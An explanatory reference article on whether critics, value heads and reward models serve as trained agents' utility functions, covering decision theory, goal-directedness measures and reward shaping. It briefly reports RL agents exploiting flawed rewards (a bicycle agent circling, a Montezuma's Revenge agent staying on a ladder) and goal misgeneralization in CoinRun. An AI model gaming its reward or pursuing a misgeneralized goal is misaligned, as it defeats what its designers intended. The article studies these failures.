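# Critics, value heads and reward models as utility functions of trained agents

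## What are critics, value heads and reward models, and which of them act at deployment?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Engineers have trained chess programs, traffic-light controllers and the language models behind chatbots this way.

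Such training often also uses an estimate of how good a situation or an answer is. Many agents have a critic, a separate neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will go on to collect. The network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has two outputs, and one of them, the value head, predicts the result of the game from the current position. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and use its scores as the reward.

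All three look a good deal like a utility function, which in decision theory is a score for outcomes such that an agent's choices maximise its expected value. Whether any of them is the utility function of the trained system matters because some definitions of alignment, the agreement between an AI system and the people it serves, compare two utility functions. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, gives a person the utility U_H and an AI system the utility U_A. The system counts as aligned if it keeps the person's order of preference: whenever U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂), U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂) as well. As a measure of misalignment Jiang takes the average, over pairs of actions, of

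|[U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)]|.

The measure is sensitive to scale. If the person's utilities for two answers are 3 and 1 and the system's are 30 and 10, both rank the answers in the same order, but the measure is still 18. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) avoids this by first bringing both functions to a common scale. Its alignment score is 1 when the person's and agent's preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite.

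Either way, somebody has to supply U_A. This is easy in an example from Sourbut and colleagues, where two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A payoff table gives each car 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, less a penalty for congestion. A trained network comes with no such table, so people may use whichever available number most resembles a utility. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of trust between people and autonomous systems, defines value alignment as near-equality of the machine's utility and the user's. It describes the optimal Q-function, a value estimate of the kind explained below, as giving "the utility to be gained". *ARCANE* (2025), a framework in which one agent directs others, uses the term "proxy utility" for what the workers optimise, and says it should rank outcomes as the stakeholder's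 true utility does.

Some notions of alignment do not require a U_A. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates notions that concern a system's observable behaviour, such as whether it reliably does the tasks its users set, from a notion that concerns its optimisation target, the state of affairs it works to bring about. Someone who cares only about behaviour can test the outputs without identifying a utility function. Jha and colleagues connect the second notion with the fear that very capable systems might escape human control. It concerns something behind the outputs, so someone who cares about it wants to know which number, if any, represents the target.

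### Reward, return and value

Suppose a robot is at a fork in a corridor. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 2 and the episode ends. If it goes right, it gets no reward yet and enters a hall, where it can press a button for a reward of 10 or leave for no reward. Either choice in the hall ends the episode. The robot's policy, its rule for choosing, is to pick each option with equal probability at both the fork and the hall.

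The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, going right and then pressing the button has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines the value function V of a policy as the expected return from a state when the agent follows that policy. The Q-function is the same expectation with the first action fixed. In the hall, the coin toss makes V equal to 5. At the fork, Q is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for going right and 2 for going left, so V, the average of the two, is 3.25. The advantage of an action is its Q minus V, which is +1.25 for going right and −1.25 for going left.

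All these values depend on the policy as well as on the rewards, because a value is a forecast of the reward a particular agent will collect, given how it will behave later. If the robot always presses the button, V in the hall becomes 10 and Q for going right becomes 9, although no reward has changed. Chi and colleagues note that at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. The values of such a policy are the optimal V and Q. In the example, that policy is to always go right and always press the button.

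The most direct use of such numbers is to choose actions with them. Q-learning estimates the optimal Q-function, and DQN (deep Q-network), a system that learned to play Atari video games, does so with a neural network. The open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) therefore classifies DQN as a value-based method. The network outputs one estimate for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for some random moves to explore. DQN has no separate actor, so without the estimates it would have no policy.

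### One update of an actor-critic agent

In actor-critic methods, the actor assigns probabilities to the actions available in a state, and the critic estimates V for the same state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method.

Suppose that the robot's actor still gives each direction at the fork a probability of one half, and that its partly trained critic estimates a return of 3 from the fork and 4 from the hall. The robot goes right, gets a reward of 0 and arrives in the hall. The estimated return from the fork is now 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the estimated advantage is the difference between this and the critic's earlier estimate, 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains the advantage as how much better or worse the action is than the critic's estimate.

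The algorithm then moves the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the action taken, by an amount proportional to the advantage. Suppose the actor consists of just two scores, both starting at 0, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into probabilities. A step of size 1 changes the scores to 0.3 and −0.3, which raises the probability of going right from 0.50 to about 0.65. A negative advantage would have lowered it. To limit how far each update moves the policy, PPO clips the ratio of the new probability to the old, here about 1.3, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) explains.

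The critic is then updated to reduce its loss, the squared difference between its estimate and the target, (3 − 3.6)² = 0.36. A step that closes half the gap raises its estimate for the fork to 3.3. This target is "bootstrapped", meaning that it is partly based on the critic's own estimates, as in the traffic-signal study. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a controller for a vibrating beam, instead trains the critic on the returns that actually followed. Meanwhile, the true value of the fork has risen from 3.25 to 3.61 because the robot now goes right more often. Since the critic's estimates help change the policy, the value it is trying to estimate keeps changing too.

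The beam-control paper includes a standard lemma that subtracting from the return any number that depends only on the state leaves the actor's average update unchanged. This is because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the subtraction's effects on the updates for different actions cancel out on average. When the advantage is an observed return minus the critic's estimate, then, the critic's role is to make the updates less noisy. A critic with badly wrong values would slow learning down, but it would not change the average direction of the actor's updates. This is less true with bootstrapping. If the critic is wrong about the hall, the error enters the advantage of going right and can push the actor toward the wrong action.

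Other methods give the critic much more influence over what the actor learns. *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one in which the critic is a Q-function and the actor learns by maximising the critic's score for the actor's own action. This critic is still used only in training. The actor works from observations, but the critic needs the exact state of a simulator, which isn't available outside the simulator. A PPO critic could in principle keep running after training, but *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) notes that the actor determines the actions in both training and evaluation, and that the critic "performs no function at evaluation time".

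### One network with two heads

AlphaZero has both parts in a single network. Twenty shared layers process the position and feed two heads. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head gives one number. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had the program play against itself and scored each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The value head learned to predict that score. A tree search uses both heads to explore possible continuations and then picks the move, and the policy head learned to imitate the search's choices. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes this set-up in the terms used above. The reward is the result of the game and is 0 at every earlier move, and the discount factor is 1, so the value is the expected result.

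The value head still influences moves after training because the search also runs in match play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied training runs in which the value head had a second use. In four out of five self-play games, a side resigned once the value gave it an expected score of 5% or less. But one can switch the search off and read the move probabilities from the policy head alone, as McGrath and colleagues did to trace how the network's preferences among openings developed. The value head is then still attached but has no effect on the choice of move, so whether a part acts at deployment can depend on how someone runs the system.

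### Training a language model on preferences

Unlike a game of chess, most tasks people give a language model don't end in a score. Preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, builds a reward from people's judgements instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the same stages as the standard pipeline. First the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Then labellers rank several of its answers to the same prompt, between four and nine for InstructGPT, and each ranking is split into pairs, so nine answers give 36. A reward model learns from these pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score. The first answer's score minus the second's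 is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the first, so a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%. Because only the difference matters, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own answers scored 0 on average.

In the last stage, PPO trains the language model, which is now the actor. The model gets a prompt, writes an answer and receives the reward model's score, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which is the version from before this stage. PPO also uses a critic, which readers easily confuse with the reward model, especially since Ouyang and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model. The reward model scores a finished answer, while the critic estimates, partway through an answer, how much reward is still to come if the current model finishes it. PPO uses that estimate to compute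 advantages.

Once training ends, the language model can write answers without either network. An exception is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model drafts N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The two models together then choose the answer, but the language model itself is unchanged. Liu and colleagues also describe direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

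Where a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, developers can also do without human comparisons. The reward is then typically 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Liu and colleagues name one prominent method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score where PPO would use a critic's estimate. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, and a correct answer scores 0.75 above it. A model trained this way may never have had a critic, a value head or a reward model.

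In the table, only DQN and AlphaZero use a value estimate in their ordinary way of acting.

| System | What the estimate predicts | What it does in training | Consulted when the trained system acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q: the discounted return after each possible action | Selects actions and helps to form its own next targets | Yes; the agent takes the action with the highest estimate |
| AlphaZero | Value head: the expected result of the game, from −1 to +1 | Guides the search, whose choices the policy head learns to imitate | Yes, through the search; no, if the policy head plays alone |
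| PPO agent | Critic: the return from the current state under the current policy | Supplies the advantage for the actor's update | No |
| Language model trained with a reward model | Reward model: which finished answer labellers would prefer. Critic: the reward still to come | The reward model supplies the reward; the critic supplies the advantage | No, except that best-of-N sampling uses the reward model |
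| Language model trained on automatically checked answers | With GRPO, there is no learned estimate. With PPO, a critic predicts the reward still to come | The checker supplies the reward; a group average or a critic supplies the baseline | No |

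## What must a number inside a system do to count as its utility function?

A part of a system can influence its choices without being its utility function. And a reward model that engineers switched off after training might still correctly describe what the trained system prefers. To judge such cases, we need to know what a utility function is. Decision theory has a precise answer, in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

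### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists its four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
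- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery that yields A or C.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a lottery between B and C at least as much as the same lottery with A in place of B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey these axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The expected utility of a lottery L is

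EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on.

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then find Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and varying the odds. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 4. Each new number is 4u + 1, where u is the original utility, and the new numbers represent the same preferences. We can multiply u by any positive number and add any constant, but no other change is allowed.

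Jiang's measure of misalignment is sensitive to scale. By the theorem, multiplying a set of utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent, so an agent can count as misaligned with itself under this measure.

An agent that breaks an axiom has no utility function, and many people break one. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing, and many choose the second. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No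 utility function satisfies both. A trained network could be inconsistent in the same way, and then nothing inside it could be its utility function in the strict sense. We could only ask how closely some number inside it approximates one.

The traveller's utilities came from choices alone. The theorem assumes nothing about how an agent makes its choices, which could be by calculating expected utilities, following rules of thumb or looking up answers in a table. A utility function in this sense is a summary of the agent's preferences, and it can exist even if no part of the agent contains it.

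### A summary of choices or a working part

People who speak of an AI system's utility function often mean a part that the system consults when it decides what to do. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether utilities play a similar causal role in human beings. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend "mentalism", the view that preferences and utilities are real states that help produce behaviour, against "behaviourism", the view that they merely redescribe it. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing agents but argues that advice on how to choose requires the behaviourist one. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* argues for the behaviourist reading even in explaining what people do, on the ground that many deliberate and reasonable choices lack the mental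 causes that mentalism requires.

The two views require different evidence. A strict behaviourist accepts only choices as evidence, and treats two theories as equivalent if they predict the same choices. To find a trained agent's utility function, they would offer it many options, record its choices and fit a function to them. If the function matched every choice, nothing found inside the network could count against it.

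For a mentalist, an agent's choices can leave open a real question about what produced them. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who picks the medium apple from a large, a medium and a small one, but picks the small one when the large one is missing. No single ranking of the apples produces both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or seeking approval, or may have preferences about combinations of apple and setting. All these explanations fit the guest's choices, but Dietrich and List hold that they differ, because they involve different processes in the guest and may lead to different predictions about new situations. To choose between them, they would use the guest's own reports, psychological data and further choices as evidence. With a neural network, researchers can also alter the internal process and see whether the choices change.

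Mentalism allows a utility to exist without a separate location in the system. Dietrich and List recognise a preference by its role in motivating action, and they reject attempts to replace such states with brain processes in economic explanation. By that standard, a network might have a real utility spread over millions of weights, with no output that gives its value. Identifying the utility with a critic, a value head or a reward model is a stronger claim, because it implies that one separate part has this role and that anyone can read the number from it.

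The purpose of a definition of alignment determines which view it needs. Jiang's definition compares how a person and a system rank answers, so an accurate summary of the system's preferences would be enough. But nobody can observe a system's choices in every situation, and a summary that fits the known cases may fail in others. A working part might show what the system will aim for in a new situation, and engineers might be able to change that aim by changing the part. The part would also be a natural candidate for what Jha and colleagues call the optimisation target, which underlies the observable behaviour.

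### Four tests

These demands can be separated into four tests. The division is this reference's own and not a standard one.

A number passes the type test if it scores outcomes themselves, apart from beliefs about what will follow. The test relies on a distinction in Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, which assigns utilities to outcomes, such as a wet walk, and probabilities to states of the world, such as rain. When rain becomes more likely, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home falls, but the utility of a wet walk stays the same. A number that changes with the probability of rain is therefore not a utility in Savage's sense. The value estimates used in reinforcement learning are forecasts, so they look more like expected utilities.

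The fit test is whether the agent chooses the options that the number ranks highest. The use test is whether changing the number changes what the deployed agent does. The transfer test is whether fit and use still hold in situations unlike those in training. A number that serves as a summary of the agent's choices must pass the type and fit tests, and also the transfer test if people are to rely on it in new situations. It need not pass the use test, which matters only for the claim that the number helps produce the agent's behavior.

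A number can pass one test and fail the next. For example, an apple-picking robot might have a meter that scores each apple for ripeness. The score depends only on the apple, so it passes the type test as a utility for having that apple in the basket. If the robot always picks the largest apple, ripe or not, the meter fails the fit test. If the robot instead always picks the ripest apple, but judges colour through a camera that isn't connected to the meter, the meter passes the fit test. It still fails the use test, because an engineer could reverse all its scores and the robot would pick the same apples.

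Suppose the engineer then connects the meter, so that the robot picks whichever apple has the highest score. Reversing the scores now makes the robot pick unripe fruit, so the meter passes on use as well. But the robot uses the meter only on objects it recognises as apples, and it has only seen red ones. In an orchard of yellow apples, it recognises none and grabs whatever is nearest. The meter might score yellow apples accurately, but it no longer affects the robot's choices, so it fails on transfer.

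### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Few trained agents take the top-ranked action every time, so fit is usually a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this fit called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random.

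The calculation begins with a candidate utility U. Next comes a model of how an agent pursuing U would behave, and the model has to allow for agents that do so imperfectly. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, as measured by entropy. That way the model assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its level of success. When there is one decision to make, these policies give action a the probability

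π_β(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The parameter β expresses how reliably the agent pursues U. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. A negative β favours actions with low utility.

The last step is to find the β whose policy best predicts what the agent actually does. The yardstick is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the agent's choices. From this one subtracts the log-probability under random guessing, which is ln(1/n) for n actions:

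MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a)] − ln(1/n).

The average E is over the actions that the agent really takes.

For example, suppose an agent has two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and takes the better one 90% of the time. The model gives the better action a probability of e^β/(e^β + 1). Its predictions are best when this probability is also 90%, at β = ln 9, or about 2.20. The average log-probability is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.693 for random guessing. The MEG is the difference, ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Since e^0.368 is about 1.44, the probability the model gives the agent's actual choice is, on geometric average, 1.44 times what a coin toss would give it.

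An agent that always took the better action would have a MEG of ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two actions, and one that chose at random would have a MEG of 0. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the MEG, because the best β becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same. The scale of a utility is arbitrary in the theorem too.

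The measure departs from the theorem when an agent works against the candidate utility function. The theorem allows only positive rescaling, because a negative factor reverses every preference, but MEG also accepts a negative β. If the agent takes the better action only 10% of the time, the best prediction comes from β = −ln 9 and the MEG is again 0.368. An agent that always took the worse action would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the agent's result is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They also suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. This change is essential for questions of alignment, because a system that reliably did the opposite of what its user wanted should not count as a good fit to the user's utility function.

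In tasks with several steps, an action also affects what the agent can do later, so the algorithm replaces U(a) with a "soft" Q-value, which includes the utility still to come if the agent continues to act with the same β. The algorithm raises β if the real agent collects more utility than the model does and lowers it if the agent collects less.

MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent heads for a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As expected, when the agent acted at random more often, its MEG for the environment's reward fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy each time. Its MEG for the reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. They also used a neural network to search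 for the utility that best predicted the behaviour, and the MEG for that utility stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the wider reward did. The reward for which a policy is optimal may therefore not be the utility that best predicts its behaviour.

A search of this kind can also succeed too easily, because any agent that acts without randomness has maximum MEG with respect to a utility that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect little insight from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. A candidate that training has already fixed, such as a reward model's scores, is harder to fit to the agent's behaviour after the fact.

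MEG depends only on behaviour, so it can't settle whether an agent uses the candidate. The apple-picking robots with connected and disconnected meters make the same choices and would get the same score. A high MEG in one setting also doesn't guarantee a high MEG in another. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different parts of the environment. They suggest measuring behaviour under deliberate changes to the environment, which might separate an agent's true goals from ones that coincide with them in training.

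### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, but a system can be far from random without having any use for a goal. A falling stone is an example. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already developed a method with a more demanding comparison. They describe a system in two ways: as a device, with a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, with a goal and a tendency to take the best actions for it. If both descriptions are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

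P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals considered, with each goal weighted by its prior probability. M_device is the same average over rules.

One test of the method used a triangle moving through a small grid with balloons in four colours. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

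A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature near the setting". MEG would give the thermostat the maximum score if each of its actions were the single best one for keeping the temperature near the setting. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is a much clearer case. It plays well even without search, by reacting to the position on the board. Describing it as a device requires an enormous list of weights, but it can be described in a few words as an agent with the goal of winning at Go. Winning can therefore be its utility in the sense of a summary, even though it uses no value estimate when it plays this way.

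Applying the method to behaviour in a changed environment can also help with transfer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use it to define cases where an agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. For example, their agent in the video game CoinRun often ran past the coin it had learned to reach. In such cases the reward is low, but the agent description still predicts the behaviour better than the device description. The researchers checked the definition in a grid where they moved the goal after training. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

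These probabilities depend on which goals and rules the observer considers, and on how likely each seems beforehand. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle set out for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted better when they assumed that an agent keeps one goal, but the agent description fitted much better when they allowed agents to switch goals. Including every computable rule and giving more weight to shorter ones would avoid a hand-picked list, but the result could not be computed. A computable alternative that also penalises slow rules may make everything look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on complicated goals.

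Langosco and colleagues add that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. MEG needs no prior, but someone has to choose the candidate utility and the variables it depends on, and run many policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and warn that larger settings may require too much computation. For a large network, checking a sample of choices against the candidate's ranking is easier. Altering the candidate while the agent is running would also test whether the agent uses it, which neither method can determine from behaviour alone.

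## Is a value estimate the same kind of quantity as a utility?

A value function scores a situation by the reward the agent can expect to follow from it. Savage's utilities score outcomes, and a separate set of probabilities weights those scores to give an expected utility. Values and utilities are easy to confuse because a situation with good prospects usually seems a good one to be in.

### The key and the chest

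Suppose an agent stands beside a locked chest, holding the key. At each step it can open the chest, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives no reward and changes nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to open the chest at once, so the optimal value of holding the key is 1. The value of the end state is 0, because no reward can follow it.

These numbers are in an odd order if we read them as utilities. The agent was rewarded for opening the chest, yet the state with the chest open has a value of 0 and the state with the chest still locked has a value of 1. This is because V includes only future reward, so it drops to 0 once the chest is open.

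As with the robot in the corridor, the value depends on the policy. If the agent opens the chest with probability one half at each step, the value of the key drops to about 0.91. If the lock has a 50% chance of jamming permanently at the first turn, the key is worth only 0.5 even under the best policy. The value also depends on the discount factor. Suppose a second key opens a chest three steps away that pays 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second key is worth 0.9³ × 1.2, or about 0.87, so the agent should prefer the first. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes the second key worth about 1.16, so the agent should prefer it.

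The agent's later behaviour and the state of the lock are facts about what will happen, so V fails the type test for the same reason that the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home does. The discount is less clear, because impatience could count as part of what the agent wants. In that case, the discounted return of a complete episode is a valid utility function over episodes, but V is still a forecast, the expected value of the part of that return still to come.

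V is a forecast, which makes it very useful for choosing actions. A one-step lookahead adds the reward for an action to the discounted value of the state it leads to. Opening the chest scores 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and waiting scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent opens it. Now suppose someone mistakes V for the utility and builds an agent that receives the value of its current state at every step instead of the reward. If this agent opens the chest, it gets 1 for the present step and 0 afterwards. If it waits forever, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It therefore keeps the key forever, even though its value estimates contain no error.

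Chess has the same structure on a larger scale. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the utility of a player who cares only about winning: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. This player protects the queen only because that helps to win. An accurate value function gives a high score to many positions in which the player is a queen ahead, so an agent that collected this score at every move would benefit from delaying checkmate.

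### Treating means as ends

An agent that collects pure V is an extreme case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask what happens when a reward function contains only a little value by mistake. They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from positive scaling and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where r is the true reward, V* is the optimal value function and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Their agent runs for ever and maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. V* is accordingly a relative value, the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average.

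The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and the worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

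Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, an agent that maximises r̂ ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The agent has to wait a long time in the common state after each visit to the terminal goal, whereas it can receive a bonus at the instrumental goal on every step.

For example, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy earns about 1.12 per step. If we set the relative value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9, so the state with the lowest reward is nearly as valuable as the one with the highest. The agent still goes on to the terminal goal when conflation is 12%, but at 13% it stays at the instrumental goal forever.

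How small a conflation can cause disaster depends on the environment. The proof in Marklund and colleagues' extended version works when ε, the chance of moving on, is below β/3 and M, the reward, is above 9/β². For a conflation of 1% (β = 0.01), that means a chance below 1 in 300 and a reward above 90,000. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, though a tiny conflation is disastrous only in a very lopsided environment. The theorem also covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of r and V*. They identify two features that make an environment dangerous, both present in the chest-and-key example: the agent cannot often revisit the states with high reward, and it can often revisit some states with high value but below-average reward.

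Such mixtures can come from the people who supply the training data. Suppose they compare short clips of behaviour and judge each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The usual learning method assumes that they judge by the rewards alone. Marklund and colleagues show that this method learns V* plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited. The conflation is then complete, and the agent in the three-state example can get stuck without extreme numbers. With ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is enough. Longer clips produce some blend of reward and value.

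Something similar may have happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the reward model had learned the value of being on the ladder.

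*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes modeling people as judging clips by the rewards in them plus the value of the final state. Under that model, the learner can infer what people want whatever they believe about the future. Van Roy explains that it learns two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for value.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add rewards for progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong in the same way. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a line of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Every move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, riding one position forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat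 this for ever. In 1998, a learning agent trained by Randløv and Alstrøm behaved much like this. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

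F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bicycle now pays back on the return trip what it gained on the way out. To see what happens in general, add up the extra rewards over an episode that starts in s₀, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the potential is 0 in terminal states, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does, and

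Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so the actions keep their order and the optimal policy stays the same. Klassen points out that these equations hold for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment.

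We can now choose Φ to make the critic output almost any value. Let the potential of holding the key be 1, its original optimal value. Opening the chest then gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, and waiting gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The optimal value of holding the key is now 0, the same as that of the end state. A perfectly accurate critic outputs 0 for every state, and the agent still opens the chest. If the potential of holding the key is 5 instead, opening gives −4 and waiting gives −0.5 per step. Holding the key now has an optimal value of −4, which is lower than the end state's, but opening immediately is still better than waiting one step and then opening, which is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1.

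A critic's values are much less constrained than utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Choosing a zero and a unit fixed the traveller's utilities for three cities, but a critic's values can change by a different amount in every non-terminal state without changing the best behaviour. Even the order in which the critic ranks states therefore need not reflect anything about the agent's choices.

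The difference can also come from initialization. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential Φ added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, even though their Q-values always differ by Φ. A critic's value estimates during training may therefore partly reflect how it was initialized.

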